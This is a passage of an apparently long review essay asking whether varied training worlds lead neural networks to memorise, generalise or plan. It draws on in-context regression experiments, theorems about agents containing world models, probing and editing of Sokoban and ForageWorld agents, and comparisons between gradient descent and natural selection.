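Other researchers have looked for the number of tasks at which a network stops memorising. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on a problem with a known best answer. Each task has eight hidden weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each made of eight numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and has to predict the sum for each new example. This is in-context learning, in which the network adapts to the examples in its input without changing its own weights.

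Raventós and colleagues varied the number of hidden lists in training and tested the networks on new ones. Two methods give useful comparisons. The memorising method knows every training list and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The general method, ridge regression, calculates the list directly from the examples:

w = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>T</sup>y

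X holds the inputs, y holds the results, σ² is the amount of noise, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps a few noisy examples from shifting the estimate too much.

Suppose that each task has a single weight, that the training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, and that a new task has a weight of 5. After one example with an input of 1 and a result of 5, the memorising method estimates the weight as 3, the closest weight from training, and further examples do not help. With a noise level of 0.25, ridge regression estimates 4 after the same example and 4.7 after four such examples.

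With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks pushed a network towards memorising and away from ridge regression. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have scored better on the training tasks.

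The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of hidden weights, from about 16,000 tasks for eight weights to about 65,000 for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A network can therefore generalise without seeing most of the possible tasks. Penalising large weights in the network lowered the threshold. Making a small network deeper or wider raised it, since a bigger network can memorise more tasks.

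#### Why the threshold exists

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a contest between how well a method fits the training tasks and how complex it is. They treat a network's answers as a mixture of the memorising and general methods. The log of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ t<sup>1−α</sup> ΔL − ΔC

where t is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training tasks, ΔC is a measure of how much more complex it is, and γ and α are constants. ΔC grows with the number of tasks, because the memorising method has to store all of them. To estimate it, the researchers ran ordinary compression software on the code and data of each method.

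Early in training, complexity matters most, so the network generalises. As training continues, the loss term grows and can overtake the complexity term, and the network starts to memorise. If α is 0.5 and γΔL is 1, doubling the extra complexity ΔC from 100 to 200 delays this switch from t = 10,000 to t = 40,000.

The formula predicted the networks' answers almost perfectly in three kinds of problem, including Raventós and colleagues' regression, with only three constants fitted for each kind. This is good evidence for the idea behind the argument from compression, that training favours short programs and that memorising more varied tasks takes a longer program. But enough training can overcome this bias. Wider networks penalised complexity less and memorised more.

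Size had the opposite effect in CoinRun, where Cobbe and colleagues' larger network generalised better, probably because their smaller network was too limited to play well by any method. It could not fit even its training levels well. A network must be large enough to hold a good general method, but beyond that point extra capacity also makes memorising easier.

#### Whether generalisation lasts

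Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold only moved closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because, in their experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained small Transformers to predict sequences of ten symbols, where each symbol depends only on the one before it, and varied the number of probability tables that generated the sequences.

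The networks' behaviour changed at two thresholds in the number of training tables. Below the first, they memorised the tables. Between the two, they generalised at first but eventually switched to memorising. Above the second, they seem to generalise indefinitely. The time before the switch grew steeply as the number of tables approached the second threshold, so a network just below it could appear to generalise permanently in an experiment of ordinary length.

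Gibson and colleagues traced the two thresholds to different causes. At the first, the parts of the network that generalise and the parts that memorise form at different speeds, and the network relies on whichever forms first. At the second, the network can no longer store and retrieve all the tables. Variety therefore preserves a general method most reliably when it exceeds what the network can store.

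*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With 10 training tasks, errors on new tasks rose during training even as errors on the training tasks fell. With 100 tasks, both kinds of error fell throughout training.

### Many tasks are not the same as different tasks

These experiments drew their training tasks from the whole range of possible tasks, so adding tasks also covered more of the range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the number of tasks and their range separately. It reports on 480 networks, each trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks spread over an angle of between 15 and 180 degrees. Some of the test tasks lay at 175 degrees, far from most of the narrower training sets. The networks did well on these only when they had trained on enough tasks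 and the tasks were spread over at least about 120 degrees. Deeper networks needed the same spread.

The same is true of agents that learn from reward. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained with 15, 30 or 45 different partners for the same total time, then had to cooperate with unfamiliar ones. Agents that had trained with more partners adapted better. But when agents trained with 60 partners that behaved alike, they did as well as ever in training and adapted worse to unfamiliar partners. CoinRun agents that had only found the coin at the right-hand end failed for a similar reason, despite training on 100,000 levels.

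### A general method need not be a plan

Enough variety of the right kind leads networks to general methods, but these methods are not searches over actions. One of them, ridge regression, calculates its answer in a single step. Gibson and colleagues found that their networks generalise by finding earlier appearances of the current symbol and predicting whatever tended to follow it. This is close to "choose whatever was good last time", the heuristic that worked for the animal in the food example.

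The regression networks might still be optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Some researchers suggest that Transformers learn from examples by running a form of gradient descent internally, with each layer improving a guess at the hidden weights. Such a network would search for an explanation of the examples, which is part of building a world model. Raventós and colleagues say more experiments are needed to test whether trained networks work this way.

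Prediction problems like these also leave a network nothing to plan, because its answer to one example has no effect on the next. They can show that variety makes memorising fail. But the argument also requires that when memorising fails in a world where actions have lasting consequences, a network will learn to search rather than learn a better heuristic.

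## Evidence of planning inside trained agents

To plan, an agent has to know what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has this knowledge, whatever its design or training. To find out whether agents also use this knowledge to plan, researchers have read and edited the activations inside trained networks.

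### What a capable agent must know

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth, n, is the number of conditions in its longest list.

The agent may do worse than the best possible agent, but its probability of reaching a goal can be lower by at most a fraction δ. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it with probability at least 0.72. This limit must hold for every goal up to depth n.

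Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that an outsider can estimate p just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does, with an error of at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table applies this formula with δ = 0.1.

| Depth of goals (n) | Largest error when p = 0.5 | Largest error when p = 0.01 |
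|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.074 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.0066 |

Agents that can achieve only shallow goals can have a very rough model of the world. The theorem ensures accurate estimates of rare events only for agents that can achieve the deepest goals. At a depth of 51, an agent could still treat a 1% chance as impossible, because the error the theorem allows is larger than the probability itself.

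The method recovers p by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must either press a left button and then see the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or press a right button and then see it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button for the likelier result. With k = 2, "at most two" has a 38% chance, so it presses right. With k = 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so it presses left. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. More pulls make the estimate finer and the goal deeper. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the chances are nearly equal, which makes the switching point less precise.

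Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

The result does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. An agent can be perfect at every goal about the next state without its choices carrying any information about p. A world model was also useless to the animal in the earlier food example, because its choice at one encounter did not affect the next.

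### Varied goals and varied worlds

This theorem applies to agents that pursue varied goals in an unchanging world. A CoinRun agent has one goal and billions of levels, so the theorem does not require it to know much. DeepMind's XLand agents come closer to meeting its conditions, because they had to reach many different goals under the same physics. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt covers changes to the world. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

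Both results start from an agent that already succeeds across the whole range, so they do not show that training on a wide range will produce such an agent. The same limit applies to a suggestion by Richens and colleagues that an animal might need a world model simply to solve either-or navigation problems at the first attempt, perhaps because failure is fatal, even without uncertain food or a complex social life. That could explain why successful animals have world models, but not how they became successful.

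Most animals also see only a small part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents with a limited view and to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal still does at least half as well as the best agent, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with the possible error rising from 0.11 to 0.19 for p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 51. For agents that see everything and do not choose at random, Cifuentes found that goals with two alternatives are enough, a much smaller set than the original proof considers.

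The extension holds even for an agent that sees nothing, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so after its first choice the best agent can wander at random until the required events happen, and it may reach a goal without noticing. The goals also refer to the true state of the world. If they referred to what the agent sees, it could perform perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. A chimpanzee racing other animals to a fig tree faces such a penalty, so the extension is a poor guide to foragers.

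Even where the original theorem applies, it does not show that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it. An outsider could recover the rules of the world from a table listing the best next move for every situation and goal, but an agent that looked up its moves there would not work out their consequences, like a chess player following a tablebase. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" for everything from video generators to policies that hold knowledge of the world only implicitly. To find out whether an agent plans, they have to study how it chooses its actions.

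### A box-pushing agent that gains from waiting

The best evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 generated Sokoban levels. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no built-in world model or search. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each update to a square depends mainly on the squares around it. The best-performing version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move.

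They compared it with other networks, including some whose structure copies a planning method. The table shows the share of new levels that each network solved after a billion training steps.

| Agent | Planning method built into the network | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image network | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures with a learned model | 84% |
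| LSTM, with a memory not laid out as a grid | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a small search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Repeatedly updates the value of each place | 56% |

The general-purpose network beat all three specialised ones. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more computation but no new information. The DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the LSTM did not improve.

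An agent that performs better after waiting does not necessarily plan, as the earlier example of a signal spreading through a maze showed. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so they did not look for plans inside the network.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for planning inside a DRC agent they had trained on the same type of levels. They used probes, simple formulas fitted to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the activations for that square, and it did far better than a probe that used the board itself.

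The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent began with an obvious path that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predicted paths became more accurate as it kept computing.

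Bush and colleagues compare this with bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal. If every position offers three moves and the goal is ten moves away, a forward search covers 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, sequences, while two searches of five moves that meet in the middle cover 2 × 3<sup>5</sup>, or 486.

To test whether the paths guide the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for walking to the boxes or for pushing a box to its target. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to mark the first step of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

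| Layer edited | Walking route, probe's edit | Walking route, random edit | Box route, probe's edit | Box route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Unlike the edits to the maze network, these edits changed the route but not the goal, so they test whether plans influence action. The plans also became readable during training as the agent began to benefit from waiting, as we would expect if it uses extra time to improve its plan.

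The levels for this test were hand-made and fairly simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on 24,000 positions from hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of the box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the network's memory to send a box in a chosen direction, the box went that way 49% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

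The edits mostly failed when the new direction would have trapped the box. This may mean that the agent checks where a push leads before making it. However, the researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that they changed the memory for only one square and left contradictory information in the rest.

### Walking in circles to buy time

The same team noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so this looks like a waste. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent was using the time to work on its plan, and they have several pieces of evidence:

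- The accuracy of the plan that the probe read rose about 60% faster during circles than at other times.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent took the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% of levels or more.
- Agents trained with a cheaper "wait" action used it in place of many of the circling steps, and the total time spent stalling stayed about the same.

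A rough calculation shows why training would keep this habit of stalling. Six extra steps lose 0.6 of reward. Failing a level loses the bonus of 10 for finishing, and if a solution would have taken 30 steps, the agent also loses up to 9 in step penalties before time runs out. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, stalling for six steps is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about three percentage points. In the team's tests, six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

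### Does the agent compare plans?

Despite this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans, predicts how good each would be and picks the best. They found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time and no activations that recorded a plan's value. The levels where the agent needed more waiting steps were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They had low confidence in their conclusion because the agent might search in a way that their tests missed.

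*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, explains much of the mechanism. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the agent's memory, each of which holds one number for every square. They classed 59 as path channels, which mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a certain direction. Some cover the next ten or so steps and others the longer term. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later move until the earlier one is over.

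Clearing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

The network builds a path in four stages:

1. It marks the first squares of a path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
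2. Its weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker weights allow the path to turn, so the path tends to turn only when it cannot go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path. The same weights then pass the negative values back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another can form.
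4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights in stage 2 encode the change in position that each move causes, so they are part of a world model that the network learned without instruction. The process resembles the earlier example of a signal that spreads along the corridors of a maze and stops at the walls. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this process to make the agent solve a 40×40 level, 16 times the area of any training level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

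The agent meets the three conditions for planning. It forms paths, drops those that run into obstacles and acts on what remains. It is less clear how far the agent evaluates the paths. It clearly rejects blocked ones, and stage 4 is a kind of comparison, but the strength of a path may not measure how good its outcome would be. The goal may also be built into the weights as a tendency to connect boxes to targets. These doubts make the agent a borderline case of a mesa-optimizer.

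### Variety, dead ends and the shape of the network

The Sokoban agent learned to plan while training on many generated levels, but the levels vary only in layout. Each has four boxes, four targets and the same rules. Two other features may matter more than this variety.

Whether an agent learns to plan also depends on its network's architecture. The LSTM agents in the 2019 comparison trained on Sokoban levels from the same generator but gained nothing from waiting before they moved, so varied levels alone were not enough. A memory laid out like the board makes it easy to extend a path from one square to the next, because the same weights apply at every square. Memory between moves may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which processes the board as a grid but stores nothing from one move to the next.

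The other feature is that mistakes are permanent. In Procgen's Maze, a wrong turn only wastes time, so an agent can find the route as it goes, but in Sokoban a wrong push can lose the level, so working out the consequences beforehand helps a lot. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player through a maze and a single mistake can be fatal. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey faced a similar situation and did best by planning when a predator was nearby and there was some cover.

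Dead ends also explain why the richest worlds do not always lead to the clearest planning. XLand 2.0 has far more variety than Sokoban, and its wide range of goals suits the theorem of Richens and colleagues. It also has dead ends, but they do much less to encourage planning because the world resets after each attempt. Sokoban's goals are less varied, but its dead ends encourage planning more. Sokoban also falls outside the theorem, which assumes that an agent can always get back to any earlier state.

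Guez and colleagues trained a large DRC network and a small one, with a single layer that runs once per move, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 Sokoban levels. After training on 10,000 levels, the large network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the small network's was 33.5 points lower. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also did worse on their training levels, probably because a small set contains too few easy levels to learn from first.

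The experiment shows that training on more levels makes agents more competent, but not that it makes them plan, because the researchers counted solved levels and did not examine how the agents solved them. A direct test would apply the probes and edits to networks trained on each number of levels. If a network that had seen 10,000 levels built paths the same way as one that had seen 900,000, the variety beyond 10,000 levels would have improved planning without causing it.

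### Foraging in a generated world

Unlike Sokoban players, who see the whole board, foraging animals see only part of their environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a game much closer to the problem these animals face. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena of 96×96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it, about 1% of the total.

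The agent eats cows, which appear at certain places and wander off from there. When it has eaten the local ones, it has to leave and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they have a clear view of it. The agent has to sleep to recover its energy, and it can't move while asleep. It earns 0.5 per step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but the agent usually dies first.

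The agent is a recurrent network with a memory of 512 numbers and no built-in map, world model or search. The researchers trained it for three billion steps, also making it predict its position relative to where it started. They then froze its weights and tested it in new arenas.

#### Exploring first, then going straight back

In a new arena, the agent walked in widening loops around its starting point until it had covered most of the ground. The loops looked like those of desert ants searching for a nest or bees on their first flights. The agent then returned to places where it had found food, usually by a direct route, although it kept exploring along the way.

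Early in training, the agents stayed near where they started and waited for food to come to them. Around the 20,000th round, a little before the halfway point, they abruptly began to travel much further and make more tools.

The researchers analysed 7,978 choices that five agents made about which places to return to. The agents favoured places where they had seen many cows and places they had visited recently. They slightly avoided places where they had met predators or had already eaten a lot. The wild chimpanzees that Villioth and colleagues studied, by contrast, preferred food patches they had not visited recently.

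The weights were frozen, so the agent must have learned each arena within the episode. ForageWorld therefore comes close to Stephens's condition for learning to be worthwhile. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck walking in small loops and died much sooner. A network with a memory of 64 numbers instead of 512 also did worse.

Returning directly to food is not enough to show planning, either in these agents or in wild primates that remember which trees fed them. The preferences the researchers measured fit a rule such as "go back to the last place with plenty of cows".

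#### Decoding where the agent will be

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also looked for signs of planning in the agent's memory. They used a linear formula to predict, from the 512 numbers, how far and in which direction the agent would be from its present position after a given number of steps, or had been the same number of steps earlier. They fitted the formula on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. For positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, it predicted better than a baseline that used the average distance travelled. One formula worked across many arenas for the same agent.

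The researchers take this as evidence that agents can plan far ahead without a world model. The evidence for memory is good, but the evidence for planning is weak, because an agent's future position can be predictable even when it has no plan. For example, if a mouse keeps a paw on the right-hand wall of a maze, an observer who knows the maze and the mouse's current position could predict its path exactly. In ForageWorld, an agent that is walking east will probably be further east in 20 steps, and one that is far from the start will probably be closer to it later, since agents regularly return there. An observer could therefore predict future positions better than chance from a memory that held only the agent's current position and heading.

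Results from agents trained without the extra goal of predicting their position strengthen this doubt. For these agents, the formula did no better than chance at recovering past or future positions. Their movement patterns barely changed, although they scored lower in large arenas. Their looping and returns to food therefore did not depend on future positions that a linear formula could read, though a more complex formula might have found them.

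The results therefore meet none of the three conditions for planning. A likely position 50 steps ahead is not a sequence of actions. The experiments do not show the agent forming a route, predicting a problem with it and replacing it, as the Sokoban agent did. The researchers also did not edit the agent's memory to see whether changing the stored future position would change where it went.

This kind of edit could show whether the third condition holds. Suppose a lake lies between the agent and a group of cows it has seen before, and the agent usually walks round the north side. An experimenter could replace the activations that mark a position on the northern path 20 steps ahead with those that mark the southern path, leaving the agent's current position and the remembered position of the cows unchanged. If the agent then walked round the south side, and random edits of the same size did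 not have this effect, the agent would be following a stored route.

The experimenter could test whether the agent evaluates routes by letting it see a predator on the northern path before it sets out. If the agent plans, the route in its memory should switch to the south before it takes a step, and editing the predator's stored position should switch the route back. If edits could change which cows the agent heads for but not its route, the agent would be remembering a destination and using a heuristic to reach it.

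## Where the comparison with natural selection holds and fails

ForageWorld puts an agent in a habitat much like a real forager's. But gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights directly, while natural selection changes brains only through which animals leave offspring. The comparison between training and evolution therefore depends on how similar both the environments and the processes are.

### Six sources of variety

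In the table, a lifetime is one animal's life or one training episode. Foraging means looking for scattered fruit in a stable forest, and DiscoGen represents the generators of 2026.

| | Changing habitat | Foraging | Procgen | XLand | XLand 2.0 | DiscoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies between lifetimes | Climate and food, mostly over many generations | Which trees are nearby and when they fruit | Layout and appearance | World, goal, co-players | World, goal, rules | Research area, datasets, parts the learner may change |
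| What stays regular within one | Nearly everything | Positions of trees | Layout | World and goal | World, goal and rules, over several attempts | The problem and its datasets |
| Must the agent discover it? | Seldom, as inherited preferences stay right for long | Yes | Mostly no, as the level is in view | Partly, as it knows the goal but not the world | Yes | Yes, by experiment |
| Are mistakes irreversible? | Some are fatal | Some are fatal, and rivals eat missed fruit | Some end the episode | Rarely | Only until the next attempt | Not before the final test |
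| Who chooses the variation? | Nobody | Nobody | Random generator | Random generator and a filter | Random generator and level replay | Random settings, within areas that people wrote |

Procgen mostly rewards a robust fixed policy that works in any level without learning about the current one. XLand 2.0, with its hidden rules, comes closest to meeting Stephens's condition for learning to evolve.

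Foraging fits this pattern better than Potts's climate swings do. The swings are slow enough for inherited preferences to evolve along with them, but a young animal has to learn where the food is even in a stable forest. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives nearly the same example, in which a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to find out for itself where the groves are. The main difference from XLand 2.0 is that foraging has no reset, so a chimpanzee that reaches a fig tree after monkeys have stripped it can't retry the same morning.

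DiscoGen also makes the learner find things out by experiment, but it exerts a different kind of pressure because it relies on a language model's ability to learn, which came from earlier training.

### The genome is far smaller than the brain

A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them. Zador calculates that naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>), so a full wiring list would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The human genome has about three billion letters of DNA, worth two bits each, which makes it about 600,000 times too small to hold that list. It has to hold rules for wiring a brain instead.

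Gradient descent is not limited by the size of a genome. In the single-player version of AdA, training adjusts each of the 353 million parameters directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the narrow route through DNA an "information funnel" and suggest that it might favour mesa-optimizers, in line with their argument that compression does. If so, animals may have evolved to plan partly because their genomes are small, and networks trained on equally varied worlds would lack that pressure.

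The contrast is weaker for some networks. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban similarly reuses its weights across the game board, so its designers had in effect imposed a bottleneck too.

Researchers can also add a bottleneck on purpose, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) did in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Their "genome" is a small network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The aim was to minimise

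J = E<sub>0</sub>(G) + γH(G)

where E<sub>0</sub>(G) is the error of the rebuilt network before it trains any further, H(G) is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much size matters.

A network rebuilt from a genome 322 times smaller than itself recognised 94% of handwritten digits without further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. On colour photographs, the rebuilt networks started well ahead of randomly initialised ones but then learned at the same rate.

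The most relevant test used HalfCheetah, in which a simulated cheetah earns reward for moving forward quickly. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as flipping over and gliding on its back, while networks that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the bottlenecked networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn their earlier solutions.

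This is good evidence that a bottleneck can remove tricks that depend on one set of conditions. But Shuvaev and colleagues did not look for planning, and a normal run requires no more foresight than sliding. The benefit also depends on the task, since a genome fitted to handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that weights generated through a bottleneck kept a simple, stable structure on two tasks, while directly trained weights were less compressible in the newest parts of the network. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) lists other ways to build a bottleneck, including reducing the number of rules that govern how connections change during learning.

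A small genome does not necessarily favour flexible behaviour in animals either. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species with a tighter genomic bottleneck should rely more on learning after birth. But DNA can encode elaborate fixed behaviour. As Zador points out, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The bottleneck favours compact solutions, as the preference for short programs does, but a compact solution need not be a planner.

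### An animal pays to think

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours planning only when its benefit outweighs the extra energy it uses. Suppose an animal that relies on habit gathers 100 units of energy a day and its brain uses 10, while an animal that plans gathers 104 and its brain uses 16. The planner has 88 units left for the rest of its body and its young, and the habitual animal has 90, so selection favours habit.

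A network rewarded only for food would favour planning in this example, because computation does not lower its score. Developers do pay for the computation, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that the largest version of AdA may not be the best choice once that cost is counted. But the cost affects which network people build, and once they have built it, gradient descent does not favour leaving part of it idle.

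This difference does not always make planning more likely in networks. A network can think up to a fixed limit per step without penalty, but to think longer it must use extra steps. The Sokoban agent did this when it walked in circles, so it faced the kind of trade-off an animal does.

Researchers could make the comparison closer by also penalizing an agent for the computation it uses within a step. If the benefit of planning outweighs the penalty only in some places, the agent might plan at junctions and follow habits elsewhere, like the third type of simulated prey in Mugan and MacIver's study. Without such a penalty, the fact that a network plans at every step is not evidence that planning would have been worthwhile for an animal.

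### Curricula replay the hard cases

Curricula leave out tasks that teach the agent nothing, while a habitat keeps presenting them. In XLand 2.0, level replay keeps a fixed-size archive of tasks. A new task enters only if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, and it replaces the task with that lowest score.

Natural selection also learns nothing, so to speak, from a season in which every animal thrives or every animal dies, because such a season doesn't change which traits spread. But these seasons still take up time, and any disadvantage of a trait can add up while they last. In a made-up example, planners leave 0.99 offspring for each one that heuristic followers leave in an ordinary generation, and 1.5 in a crisis. The result depends on how often crises come:

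| Crises | Planners' numbers relative to heuristic followers |
|---|---|
| One generation in 100 | Fall by about 45% every 100 generations |
| Every other generation | Grow by about 49% every two generations |

A curriculum can replay crises so that agents face them more often than they would in a habitat with the same range of conditions. Generated worlds can therefore penalize weak heuristics much more than such a habitat would.

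Nature has something like a curriculum, but unlike a training curriculum, it often keeps animals in familiar conditions. As Potts noted, animals can follow their preferred habitat as it moves. Competitors and predators can make conditions less familiar when they evolve too, since a better predator makes old escape routes less reliable.

A curriculum is also limited to levels its generator can produce, and it favors levels the agent does badly on, whatever method the agent would need to improve. ACCEL's agents, for example, still learned to follow walls. If curated training does produce planning, that is evidence that well-chosen tasks can do so, but much weaker evidence that random changes in a habitat would.

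### Some rules never change

All the generated worlds in a family share rules, and agents can come to rely on those rules in places where they don't hold. For example, the XLand agents that fell into chasms had only encountered places with an exit.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a person controlled the agent AdA's character during the first attempt at some tasks while AdA watched from the character's viewpoint. This worked very well in some cases, but the researchers concluded that such demonstrations can't make up for what the training tasks lack.

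Animals also rely on constants in their environment. Apes have not evolved to cope with a change in gravity, and they don't need to, because their descendants will live under the same gravity. Natural selection can therefore safely build in a fixed rule of physics. A simulator's constants, such as one generator's rule that every pit has an exit, need not hold outside that simulator, so they are less safe for an agent to rely on.

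An agent's failure outside its training family doesn't show that variety had no effect. The agent may have learned a general method for handling the features that varied in training while assuming that the rest would stay the same.

### Other players are a separate pressure

Tasks in the first XLand include other players, who compete for objects, chase the agent or cooperate with it. These players make the world harder to predict, so their effect on the agent is hard to separate from that of the landscape. Biologists face a similar problem when they try to separate the effects of diet and group size on primate brains.

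Other players might also favour planning, separately from any effect of varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this could happen in tasks that involve humans. People often pursue goals by comparing options, so a system that predicts them well has to model that process, and it could then use the same process to choose its own actions. A skilled opponent in a game might have a similar effect. The 2021 agent tended to seek out other players whatever its goal, which suggests that they shaped its behaviour. Its abilities therefore can't be credited to varied landscapes and goals alone.

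AdA is the clearer case, because its developers trained one version entirely on single-player tasks. That version improved with more attempts on over 80% of its test tasks, so learning hidden rules doesn't require other players. A second version, trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks, improved on almost 90% of its own test tasks.

The higher figure doesn't mean partners made the agent a better learner, because the second version also had a larger Transformer (265 million parameters instead of 169 million), trained for 70 billion steps instead of 100 billion, and faced different tests. The team warns against comparing results between its experiments.

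Partners brought out new behaviour in the agent. The team selected 216 cooperative tasks that one player could solve alone, and paired the agent with either a copy of itself or a partner that acted at random. Pairs of copies did much better than pairs with a random partner. In several tasks the copies worked out how to divide the work during their attempts, for example by passing objects over a wall.

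Single-player AdA still doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because its agents also had a curriculum, a long memory and a smaller trained network to imitate at the start. A stricter test would hold these constant and train two groups of agents, one with varied worlds and the same few partners, the other with the same few worlds and varied partners. Researchers could then use the kind of edits that worked in Sokoban to look for plans in both groups.

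### Does evolution say anything about networks?

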